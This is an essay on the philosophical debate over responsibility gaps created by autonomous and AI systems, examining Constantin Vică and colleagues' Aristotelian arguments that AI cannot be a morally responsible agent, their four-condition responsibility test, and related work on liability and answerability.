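# Constantin Vică on responsibility gaps created by autonomous and AI systems

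## What a responsibility gap is, and where Vică's papers enter the debate

Suppose a self-driving car hits and kills a pedestrian, and investigators find that nobody was careless. The engineers tested the software thoroughly, the manufacturer built the car to specification, and the passenger used it as the manual directs. The car swerved because of patterns its software had learned from earlier driving, and nobody could have foreseen that those patterns would make it swerve on that street. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

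Moral responsibility, the kind that makes an agent open to praise or blame, is missing here. Legal liability, a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, can exist without it. A court may order the manufacturer to compensate the family under a no-fault rule even when nobody is morally to blame.

Constantin Vică, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, approached these questions through Aristotle's philosophy. With Mihaela Constantinescu, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai, he wrote two papers arguing that AI cannot be a responsible agent and that responsibility stays with people. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about what the responsibility gap is, and whether this argument is enough to close it depends on how the gap is defined.

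### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who is responsible for what learning machines do. His argument starts from the premise that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. Later writers usually split this into a freedom condition, that the agent controlled the act and nobody coerced her, and an epistemic condition, that she knew the relevant facts and could grasp their moral meaning. Matthias needs only the factual part of the epistemic condition.

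For ordinary machines, the two conditions make it clear who is responsible. The operator learns from the manual what the device will do, and so takes over control of it, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle that behaves normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody lights a candle expecting an explosion.

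Sometimes the operator of a machine loses control of it altogether. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society covers the loss through taxes and insurance. Matthias therefore accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault even when the machine involved does not learn.

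Suppose the vehicle now has software that stores pictures of the terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to steer. It falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose the route based on data it collected after reaching Mars.

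Matthias generalises from this by following the programmer's shrinking control through successive techniques:

- The author of a conventional program can inspect every line and correct it, so every error is the author's.
- A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Its makers can only feed it test cases and watch the output.
- With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, learning may continue after the system enters service. Test results then go out of date, and some errors are the price of the learning itself.
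- In genetic programming, a simulated process of variation and selection writes the program, and the designer no longer controls even the form of the solution.

In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and an important meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times across the building will approach the best possible, but that proof does not enable it to predict or prevent this particular wait.

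Matthias rejects two ways of avoiding the gap. The first is to have a human check the machine. But a system that looks for lung cancer is used in rural clinics because no senior pathologist is there to check its results, and no human can follow sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time. The second is to stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks few citizens would accept, since simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that the machines will stay in use, that their makers and users lack the control they would need to be held responsible fairly, and that nobody is therefore responsible for a growing class of harms.

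Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after release. If a car's network stays fixed after release, its makers still cannot interpret it, but they can test the same network that will be on the road. Matthias mostly treats liability and blame together, but his conclusion about liability is weaker, because a legislature can assign the duty to pay to anyone, whether or not they controlled the system.

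The argument is most open to attack where it moves from "nobody controlled this outcome" to "nobody is responsible for it". Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats this as a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The manufacturer's responsibility seems to me to be the main point, because whoever puts an unpredictable machine among people controlled the decision to put it there. A gap remains only where that decision was reasonable, which is why the example at the start of this section has to stipulate that nobody was careless.

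### Which responsibility goes missing

"Responsibility" covers several things, and a machine can undermine one of them without affecting the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* and place Matthias's argument under the first.

| Gap | The responsibility at stake | How AI can open the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of what one intended, knew or controlled | Nobody involved in an avoidable road crash could individually have predicted or prevented it |
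| Moral accountability | A person's duty to explain reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons behind a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | A public official's duty to explain actions to a public forum | A government leans on private AI systems, and discretion passes to technicians whom the public can hardly scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | A duty to pursue goals and values that society shares | Engineers or managers attend only to the technical benefits and overlook their duty to prevent harm |

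Culpability concerns what someone has already done, while active responsibility concerns acting well from now on, so a gap in active responsibility can exist before any accident. The gaps also need different remedies. A manufacturer that publishes a full account of a crash has explained itself, but may still have found nobody who deserves blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Their driving example involves a driver, a car maker, two software companies, other drivers whose data feed the system, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing body. Any of these may contribute to an avoidable crash and have a good excuse, because none could reasonably have foreseen it. People in bureaucracies and corporations had excuses of this kind long before AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if the excuses become routine, the people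 who build and run the systems will have less reason to take care, victims will be less likely to get compensation, and angry people will look for a scapegoat.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, also considers the person affected. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) starts from the freedom and epistemic conditions, the first of which he calls the control condition. He traces both to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, where an action must originate in the agent and the agent must not be ignorant of what she is doing. He assumes that AI systems have neither free will nor awareness, so only humans can be responsible. He does not argue for this assumption in the paper, and he says it leaves open which humans are responsible and whether they always can be.

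Coeckelbergh adds answerability, which means being able to explain one's action, with reasons, to the person it affected. The usual reason for wanting AI systems that people can explain is that a doctor or driver ought to know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh's further reason is that the patient, or the pedestrian's family, has a claim to hear why she did it. An engineer could understand a system perfectly and still fail them by saying nothing. Answerability is close to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's moral accountability, though Coeckelbergh ties the duty to explain more closely to whoever bore the consequences. Both sets of distinctions come from these authors, not from Vică.

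### Many hands

Responsibility for real accidents is harder to assign than in the opening example. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Coeckelbergh lists who might be responsible: the software's developers, the company that made the car, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian, and the state as regulator. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. Coeckelbergh adds that "many things" may also have contributed, for example if a faulty sensor gave bad data to software that worked correctly. He also points to the role of time, because developers and data suppliers may have done their work years earlier and for another purpose.

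*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, describes a true responsibility gap as a case in which there is no responsible person to find. It contrasts this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew had left doors open, nobody had checked them, the ship was unstable, and its designers had fitted no warning lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for how much.

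Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, by contrast, treat many hands as one cause of a culpability gap. I think both views can be right about different accidents. Better records and a patient inquiry will help where at least one contributor was careless, as on the ferry. But if every contribution was small and everyone has a good excuse, even a complete inquiry may still leave nobody to blame.

### Whether there is a gap at all

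The same chapter also argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Daniel Tigard had already gone further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denying that the gap exists. Tigard argues that pessimists who want to halt the technology and optimists who want to bridge the gap both wrongly assume there is one. Tigard sees moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices, and blaming someone who had full control is only one of them. After a harm, we can also ask people to explain themselves, demand that they put things right, and correct whatever went wrong. Tigard thinks practices of this kind can extend to the machines themselves.

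This is a good reply to anyone who thinks no responsibility is left once control fails, but a weaker one to Matthias, who asked whether blame would be just. We can have ways of responding to the car's manufacturer even if it doesn't deserve blame, as in the opening example. The flexibility Tigard describes therefore shrinks the gap in accountability more than the gap in culpability.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, takes the disagreement as a sign that the concept itself is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. The car can illustrate both, though the illustration is mine. If the crash destroyed the only record of who had approved a software update, investigators face an epistemic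 gap. If the design expects a passenger to take over in half a second, while the company that could change it has no duty to do so, control is misaligned, and one can object to that before there is a fatal crash.

The proposal conflicts with the Cambridge chapter, in which not knowing whom to blame does not count as a responsibility gap. So a philosopher who claims to have closed "the gap" may have shown that somebody is always responsible, that we can find out who is, or that the right people have control. An argument that responsibility stays with humans bears on the first claim but may not bear on the other two.

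### Vică and the two papers

Vică earned his doctorate in 2011 with a thesis on web technology and its cognitive, moral and political challenges. The University of Bucharest's *Associate Prof. Constantin Vică, PhD* lists him as associate professor of philosophy, vice-rector and, since 2023, a member of the Romanian government's Scientific and Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 he also published a book in Romanian whose title translates as *Algorithmic Civilization and Life in the Digital World*. Since 2024 he has been a researcher on avataResponsibility, a European Research Council project that Constantinescu leads. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project studies moral responsibility when people and organisations act through avatars.

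His work on responsibility for AI rests mainly on two papers, both with Constantinescu as first author:

- Constantinescu, Voinea, Uszkai and Vică, *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, in *Ethics and Information Technology*, volume 23, issue 4, pages 803–814 (2021). The PhilPapers index of philosophy publications carries it under that year.
- Constantinescu, Vică, Uszkai and Voinea, *Blame It on the AI?*, in *Philosophy & Technology*, volume 35, issue 2 (2022). Constantinescu's page on PhilPeople, the directory attached to PhilPapers, shows this paper twice, once under 2021 and once under 2022. They are one article, and Constantinescu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates it to 2022.

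The first paper is about what "responsible" should mean in "responsible AI", and the second is about whether an AI system that gives moral advice could itself be to blame. Neither is centrally about the responsibility gap, and I found no other paper by Vică that is. None appears in the 2021, 2025 or 2026 entries of PhilPeople's *University of Bucharest Department of Philosophy* or among the avatar project's publications in CORDIS's *Avatar agency*, though these lists are not a complete bibliography. Constantinescu has written about gaps directly without Vică, alone in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* and with the business ethicist Muel Kaptein in *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations*.

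## The 2021 paper on practical wisdom and responsible AI

Vică and Voinea, who both co-wrote the 2021 paper, had already discussed responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Ethics of the Future* (2019). They follow the French philosopher Vladimir Jankélévitch in holding that moral responsibility concerns acts that have not happened yet and duties we still have to fulfil. They focus on this prospective responsibility and say little about retrospective responsibility, which is responsibility for what someone has already done. They complain that debates about technology mostly look at the harm existing devices do, while the industry refuses to acknowledge its part in shaping the future.

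Vică and Voinea recognize the difficulty behind the responsibility gap. They worry that machine learning is opaque, because programmers can check a system's results but cannot follow how it reached them. They do not ask whether this excuses the programmers. They argue that technology is never neutral, so whoever chooses a technology also chooses certain values and decides who will gain power and who will lose out. They also ask who owes a duty of care to people who lose their jobs to automation, and suggest that the state tax robots and the owners of AI systems to pay for a basic income. Such a duty does not depend on anyone being at fault. But if responsibility concerns only the future, it is hard to say what we are doing when we blame someone for a crash. The 2021 paper returns to responsibility for past events.

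### The machine or its makers

By 2021, people used "Responsible AI" to describe almost anything, from a system's technical features to privacy to blame for past harm. The four authors ask what it means in the moral sense and consider two places to put the responsibility.

One candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Some philosophers favour this view because they think moral agency comes in degrees, or because a robot might one day behave exactly as a moral person would. Their opponents require consciousness, sentience, the ability to deliberate, or beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä would reject even a machine with the right capacities, because engineers gave it those capacities and it did not grow into an autonomous agent. Others think AI cannot belong to a moral community because it does not understand why the community's norms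 matter.

The alternative is to hold the developers responsible. Everyone accepts that adult humans can be responsible, and design directly affects people's lives. The four authors introduce the responsibility gap as an obstacle to this approach. They spend only a few sentences on it, citing Matthias's argument and adding the problem of many hands. They are also dissatisfied with proposals to share responsibility between people and machines, because it is unclear what sharing would mean in practice.

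### Against fixed moral rules

An engineer might hope to avoid the problem by programming moral rules into the machine. The rules could come from Kant's ethics of duty, from utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the most happiness, or from the lists of principles common in medical ethics. The four authors call this a top-down approach and raise three objections:

- Kantian and utilitarian ethics are theories for persons. Applying them to a machine means assuming that it is a person or something close to one, and for Kant only a being that can give itself moral laws qualifies.
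- Rules turn responsibility into box-ticking and move it from people into software, so it becomes unclear what the people are still responsible for.
- The theories have problems of their own. Duties can conflict, as when every available action will kill someone. A utilitarian machine might turn into Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much pleasure from resources that maximising happiness means giving it everything.

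The objection about personhood only rules out the claim that following a rule makes a car responsible. A car can follow the rule "brake for pedestrians" without being a person, and its maker need not suppose that it is one. The worry about box-ticking is more serious, because a company that has programmed an approved rule has an excuse when the rule leads to a death.

The four authors also think fixed rules ignore differences between moral communities. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The answers fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, with a stronger preference for sparing the young in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one. These differences are evidence against a single universal rule, but a programmer could write rules that vary by country.

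The four authors prefer a bottom-up approach, in which people teach a system within the communities that will use it. They write that human supervision of the learning "would be a guarantee" that the system's decisions are responsible. But near the end they concede that nobody can guarantee this, however virtuous the developers are, because AI systems learn from data and are sometimes black boxes. The concession is correct, and it brings back the obstacle to holding developers responsible.

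### Why AI lacks practical wisdom

Their bottom-up approach is Aristotle's virtue ethics, in which an action is right if it comes from a virtuous character. They think earlier writers on AI and virtue overlooked Aristotle's account of how a good person reads a situation.

Aristotle distinguishes virtues of character from virtues of intellect. Virtues of character, or ethical virtues, such as courage and generosity, are settled dispositions in the part of the soul that desires. People are born with natural tendencies and turn them into virtues through practice, at first by imitating good people under the guidance of family and community, until acting well becomes second nature. Ethical virtue also requires the capacity for deliberate choice, which animals and children lack.

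The dianoetic virtues are the virtues of intellect. Some concern what is necessary and eternal: *episteme* (scientific knowledge), *nous* (the grasp of first principles) and *sophia* (theoretical wisdom). Others concern what could be otherwise: *techne* (skill in making things) and *phronesis* (practical wisdom), the ability to judge rightly what to do in a particular situation. Ethical virtue depends on phronesis. A generous person wants to give, but she needs phronesis to see whom to help, when and how much, and no general rule settles these questions.

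The four authors grant that machine-learning systems might display *nous* or *episteme*, which they think require only study. In their view, phronesis also requires practice in changing situations, and a machine without phronesis cannot have ethical virtues or be morally responsible. They add that machines have no appetites or desires, so they have nothing from which ethical virtues could develop.

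The claim about practice is open to objection because a system that learns by trial and error gets a great deal of practice with particular cases. The statistical patterns it learns also look more like experience than like *episteme*, which for Aristotle concerns things that cannot be otherwise. The argument from desire is stronger, because a system without desires cannot have trained them to follow good judgement, however accurate its outputs are. But this argument will convince only readers who accept Aristotle's account of character.

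In the University of Bucharest's 2023 interview with the four authors, *De câțiva ani am construit, la Centrul de Cercetare în Etică Aplicată*, Uszkai said that if AI cannot be a moral agent, moral responsibility can belong only to the people or organisations behind it. This follows only if somebody must be responsible, which Matthias denied. Constantinescu was more cautious in the same interview, saying that responsibility falls primarily on the people who adopt the systems' decisions and put them into practice, and placing those people in a network where organisations have more influence than individuals.

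### What designers should do

The four authors group the practical consequences under three headings taken from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. One of these, ethics by design, concerns the system's capacity for moral decisions. They recommend treating AI as an assistant or a tool because it lacks phronesis. They also question whether a fully virtuous machine would be desirable. It would have to act without supervision and choose its own purposes, and it might then be wrong to make it serve us.

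Ethics in design concerns how people build the systems. Developers need to notice their own biases, protect privacy and think about whether a robot should look human, especially if children will use it. Ethics for designers concerns the developers' own character. The four authors recommend ethical counselling from development to use, and training that is tailored to the particular technology and uses thought experiments, scenarios and stories. They cite an experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues in which a professional code of ethics seemed not to affect software developers' decisions. They offer no comparable evidence that training developers' character works better.

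In the interview, Vică argued for training. Codes of ethics help people understand the moral side of what they do, Vică said, but nobody can codify responsibility completely or for every context. Virtues develop slowly, through practice in a community, and can't be downloaded or installed like computer programs. The 2021 paper adds that people can hardly develop virtues in an immoral environment, so a company that trains its engineers while keeping questionable business practices should not expect much from the training.

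### Whether better designers close the gap

The case for training rests on a claim about how prospective and retrospective responsibility are related. The four authors hold that an agent can take on prospective responsibility only if it can also be retrospectively responsible, that is, open to praise or blame for what it did voluntarily and deliberately. On this view it makes no sense to give a car a duty of care, because nobody could justly blame the car for neglecting it. Prospective responsibility also affects retrospective responsibility, since a developer who does not practise virtue now will act badly later and deserve blame then.

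This helps with some apparent responsibility gaps. Aristotle blames people for ignorance they brought on themselves, such as by getting drunk or not bothering to find out. Similarly, a developer who skipped a test that any conscientious colleague would have run cannot excuse a crash as unforeseeable. Better training also raises what we can reasonably expect a developer to foresee.

But training cannot make anyone blameworthy for harm that even conscientious people could not have foreseen. Suppose careless testing causes eight of a company's ten crashes, and nobody could have foreseen the other two. Perfect training would prevent the eight, leaving only the two for which nobody deserves blame. Better designers reduce the harm, which matters more than having someone to blame, but they do not close the gap in culpability.

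The four authors answer that we should compare their approach with the available alternatives, not with an ideal solution. That is a good reason to train designers, but it does not settle who is responsible for the two remaining crashes. Vică accepted this limit in the interview, saying that risks fall but do not disappear when the makers of AI become more attentive and morally engaged.

### Taking responsibility voluntarily

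Perhaps someone could choose to be responsible for the remaining harm. Maximilian Kiener (2025), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that taking responsibility is a "normative power", an ability to create a duty just by declaring it, as people do when they promise.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a version of this in 2015. They wanted a senior military officer to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding the post. Kiener objects that an officer who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she accepted it, and that accepting blame cannot make her deserve it if she was not at fault, just as declaring oneself worthy of hatred does not make hatred fitting.

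Kiener proposes that someone who helped build or use the system can make herself answerable for a harm, even after the event, by taking on a duty to explain it to the victims, and perhaps to apologise and prevent it from happening again. A promise is valuable partly because it gives the other person a claim that she can insist on or waive, and Kiener thinks a person injured by a machine has a similar interest in having someone who owes her an answer. A stranger with no part in the harm could not meet that interest. The proposal has an obvious weakness, since nobody may come forward. Employers could make answerability a condition of certain jobs, which Kiener finds acceptable because it would not expose a faultless person to punishment.

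Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the duty often exists even if nobody volunteers. He holds that a person is answerable for harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did everything right. The example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug this off as bad luck, and he owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. If software drives the lorry, many people who developed, tested or used it may be in the driver's position, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others see.

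Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, but admits that it is not a decisive proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Still, Kiener's proposals would give the 2021 paper a better reply to the problem of unforeseeable harm than training alone does. Even though nobody would deserve blame, a developer of good character would go to the victim's family and give them an answer without waiting for a court to summon her.

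### What the law can do

The 2021 paper discusses law only briefly, citing two objections to making AI systems legal persons. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warn that individuals and organisations could use such persons as scapegoats, and S. M. Solaiman argues that the change would free humans from liability and so weaken deterrence. The four authors have more hope for technical standards, such as those of the engineering association IEEE, which come with certification and might later become binding law. Standards clarify what care requires, which makes carelessness easier to prove. They help less when a company has met every standard and its machine still kills someone.

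Strict liability, a duty to pay without proof of fault, can cover that case. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The family of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car would have to prove the damage, a defect in the car, and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, they would only have to show that a defect, or its role in the death, was likely. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national laws.

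The directive leaves some legal gaps. Discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability under it, though other laws may cover them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This situation is close to the cases that worried Matthias.

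The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right held that the existing AI Act was enough.

Even if the law covered every case, the moral question would remain open. The European Union justifies liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, and that justification gives nobody a reason to blame the company. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence in a form the family can understand, which may partly explain what happened. But the family can also win without explaining how the AI system works, so they may be fully compensated and still not know why the car swerved.

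## The 2022 paper and its four-condition test

The 2021 paper argued that machines cannot be morally responsible, mainly because they lack phronesis. In *Blame It on the AI?* (2022), Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues expand that argument into four conditions, which they call the Moral Responsibility Test. They apply it to an artificial moral advisor, an AI system that gives a person tailored moral advice but leaves the decision to them.

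They take the design from Giubilini and Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017). The user answers questions about what is right in various situations, and the software works out moral rules that fit the answers, within limits moral experts have set. The advice should be as disinterested and consistent as that of an ideal observer, but it starts from the user's values. The four authors treated such an advisor as hypothetical. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes one built from several language models.

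### From Aristotle to the test

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and pardon or even pity them for what they do involuntarily. An act is involuntary if it is forced, meaning that its starting point lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when the wind carries him off. It is also involuntary if he acts because of ignorance and regrets what he did, as when he gives someone a drink meant to save them and it kills them. The ignorance must concern the particular circumstances, since not knowing right from wrong is no excuse.

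The four authors add compulsion, as when a tyrant threatens to kill a man's family unless he does something shameful. They excuse him only if he takes no pleasure in the act, no human being could resist the pressure, and acting does less harm than refusing. Their last ingredient is deliberate choice, which Aristotle calls *prohairesis*. Put into modern terms, a morally responsible agent has to meet four conditions:

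1. **Causation:** it brings about the outcome through an action or inaction that it starts and controls.
2. **Freedom:** it acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
3. **Knowledge:** it knows the relevant details of the situation.
4. **Deliberation:** it can judge the moral significance of acting or not acting, relative to a purpose.

Something must meet the causation and freedom conditions to be an agent, and also the knowledge and deliberation conditions to be a moral agent. The four authors insist on putting agency first because something that cannot act cannot act rightly or wrongly. An encyclopaedia of ethics, for example, contains a great deal of moral knowledge but does not act. The order does not change the result, since failing any condition means failing the test, but it draws attention to whether a machine acts at all. The authors complain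 that debates about AI skip this question and go straight to whether a machine could know and reason about morality.

The conditions don't quite match Aristotle's account in two places, one of which is compulsion. Nobody would choose in the abstract to throw cargo overboard, but Aristotle thinks a captain who does so in a storm acts voluntarily at that moment, because he could refrain. Aristotle can therefore praise the captain for a sensible choice, or blame someone who gives in to a feeble threat, whereas a condition that simply requires the absence of coercion would excuse them both. The four authors reverse Aristotle's description, calling such acts voluntary in general and involuntary in the particular case.

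Deliberation raises the other difficulty. According to Book 5, a man who knowingly strikes someone in anger, without deliberating, commits an injustice, though this does not make him an unjust man. If blame required actual deliberation, he could not be blamed. The four authors acknowledge that some scholars think voluntariness is enough for responsibility. Their wording mostly avoids the problem because it requires only the capacity to judge an act morally, which the angry man had but did not use.

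### Adam's decision

The paper's main example comes from Robert Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to do nothing more, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they treat him, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam does not know what to do. A friend recommends an app trained on a vast database of ethics journals, and Adam installs it and follows its suggestion.

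Sparrow's app reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. The four authors turn it into a personal advisor that also takes in Adam's values, and ask whether the advisor is responsible for what Adam then does. They argue that it fails all four conditions for responsibility.

On causation, they say that Adam set the purpose and started the chain of events by using the app, which is only an instrument in that chain. Adam also decides whether to consent to the treatment. Even advice that makes one choice much more likely does not make the app the one who acts, whereas a human adviser can pursue her own purposes. The point about consent is convincing for an app that only advises, but it does not apply to AI agents that act without anyone's approval. The four authors think their conclusion may well extend to autonomous machines in general, but for machines that act without approval they have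 to rely on the claim that humans set the original purpose.

On freedom, they argue that the app cannot choose its own goals, and that its training data and Adam's preferences restrict what it can recommend. They compare it to a voter threatened with death, as opposed to one who has merely read an article praising a candidate. The comparison is awkward because a threat overrides the voter's will, and on their own account the app has no will to override. The app still fails the freedom condition, but coercion doesn't explain why.

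The argument about knowledge is that the app depends on what Adam tells it. It will miss something important about Zack's life unless Adam mentions it or a programmer has included a question about it. A human adviser would draw on her own experience to find the right questions. Of the four arguments, this one has weakened the most since 2022, because today's chatbots generate follow-up questions that nobody scripted, and one of them might well have more information than Adam about recovery from a coma.

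Finally, the four authors say that the app cannot deliberate because it has no moral experience or personality, and so no phronesis. They draw on Sparrow, who holds that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a technical problem does not. Sparrow imagines Charles, who takes his car to a reliable garage and follows the engineer's advice without further thought. Charles is not being shallow, and if the advice is wrong, he can tell himself that he was not at fault. Adam cannot hand over his decision in the same way, and any remorse he feels later will be about what he decided.

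The four authors conclude from the app's failure that humans always bear moral responsibility when they rely on such advice. They set aside the question of how to assign it among those humans, and therefore also the various kinds of responsibility gap.

### List's case for responsible machines

A footnote is a reply to Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares AI systems with companies. Many philosophers hold a company responsible for what it does, over and above its members. List argues that anything is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements and respond to them, has the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and controls its choice. He accepted that the AI systems of the time did not meet these conditions, but saw no reason why electronic hardware should rule a system out. He argues that being made by people does not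 rule a system out either, because parents do a great deal to shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He adds that evolutionary computing might produce systems with no human designer.

The four authors answer that even systems like these would fail their test. That will persuade only readers who already accept the test, because List's conditions require neither purposes of one's own nor the moral experience that comes from living a life. Their argument about causation is also hard to apply to a system without a designer, since such a system may serve no human purpose. The argument from moral experience is stronger, though List could fairly ask why experience should matter if the system's judgements are good.

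List also cautions against calling something responsible just to avoid a responsibility gap. If no human is to blame for the damage a hurricane does, it does not follow that the hurricane is to blame. The same caution applies to people, so the app's failure to meet the test does not show that Adam meets it.

### How advice can enlarge responsibility

People might use an advisor app to hand off a hard decision. The four authors object that this treats the app as a moral agent, which it isn't, and deprives the user of the practice needed to develop phronesis. They want the app to organise information and question the user's reasoning, as Socrates did, while the user works out the answer. In their example, a researcher has to choose among five lines of experiments with different consequences for society. The app lays out the likely outcomes of each and discusses them in light of several ethical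 theories, and the researcher decides how much weight to give each consideration.

They argue that this kind of use can increase the user's responsibility. Responsibility comes in degrees and is not a fixed quantity that people divide up. The researcher now knows more and is better placed to deliberate, so she deserves more blame for a bad choice, and more praise for a good one, than someone who chose without help. The claim about blame is persuasive, because a researcher who goes ahead after reading a clear warning has lost an excuse. The claim about praise is more doubtful, since we often admire people more for seeing the right course unaided.

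Whether real advisors would have this effect depends on their design. Voinea and Uszkai returned to that question with Ethan Landes in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, arguing that advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act morally instead of merely telling them how.

If knowing more exposes people to more blame, they also have a reason not to consult the advisor. Whether failing to consult it would excuse them depends on how the test treats avoidable ignorance.

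### Three versions of Adam

Constantinescu and colleagues present the test as a flowchart and as a short program that an advisor could run with its user. The program goes through questions about causation, freedom, knowledge and deliberation in turn, and the user counts as a responsible agent only if every answer is yes. They do not apply the test to Adam, so the three versions of his story below, and the verdicts on them, are not in their paper. In each version Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, and Zack dies.

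- **Well-informed Adam** asks the doctors about Zack's chances, talks to Zack's friends and challenges the app's reasoning before he decides.
- **Unlucky Adam** learns from the app that Zack will never wake up. He asks the doctors, who agree, because the hospital relies on the same prognostic software. The software has a fault that nobody could have found in time, and Zack would have recovered.
- **Careless Adam** gets the same wrong prognosis from the app, but here the hospital has the right one. A single phone call would have revealed the mistake, and he never makes it.

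| Version | Verdict of the code | Verdict on Aristotle's account |
|---|---|---|
| Well-informed Adam | Responsible | Responsible, because he acted voluntarily and after deliberation |
| Unlucky Adam | Not responsible, because he lacked knowledge | Excused, provided he regrets what happened |
| Careless Adam | Not responsible, because he lacked knowledge | Blameworthy, because he could have found out |

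Well-informed Adam is responsible, though he has not necessarily done wrong, and he may even deserve praise.

Unlucky Adam has a good excuse, because Book 5 classes harm that happens contrary to reasonable expectation as a misfortune. Sparrow's insistence that Adam cannot escape responsibility does not count against this, because Sparrow also says that the same kinds of facts are relevant to moral and practical decisions. On the prognosis, Adam is in the same position as Charles at the garage. The app is not responsible either, because it fails all four conditions. If the developers and doctors were as careful as the story says, they lacked the relevant knowledge too. Nobody is to blame for Zack's death, so there is a responsibility gap even though a human made the final decision. The test therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that humans always bear the responsibility when they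 rely on such advice.

The code gives the wrong answer for careless Adam, since elsewhere in Book 3 Aristotle blames people for ignorance they could have avoided. The four authors know this and distinguish culpable from excusable ignorance in a footnote. But the code checks only whether the user knows the relevant details, not the reason for any ignorance.

Elsewhere they write that we should judge people by "what can reasonably be known" in the situation. Putting that standard directly into the code would make things worse. Unlucky Adam knew everything he could reasonably have known, so he would pass and count as responsible, while careless Adam would fail and escape responsibility. The test should be whether the agent knew the relevant facts or could reasonably have found them out. List's condition, which refers to "reasonable access" to information, comes close to this.

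A defender of the test could apply it to Adam's failure to phone the hospital, since the conditions cover inaction. Adam chose not to call, nobody forced him, he knew he hadn't checked, and he could see why checking mattered. So he is responsible for not checking. Blaming him for Zack's death as well requires Aristotle's principle about avoidable ignorance.

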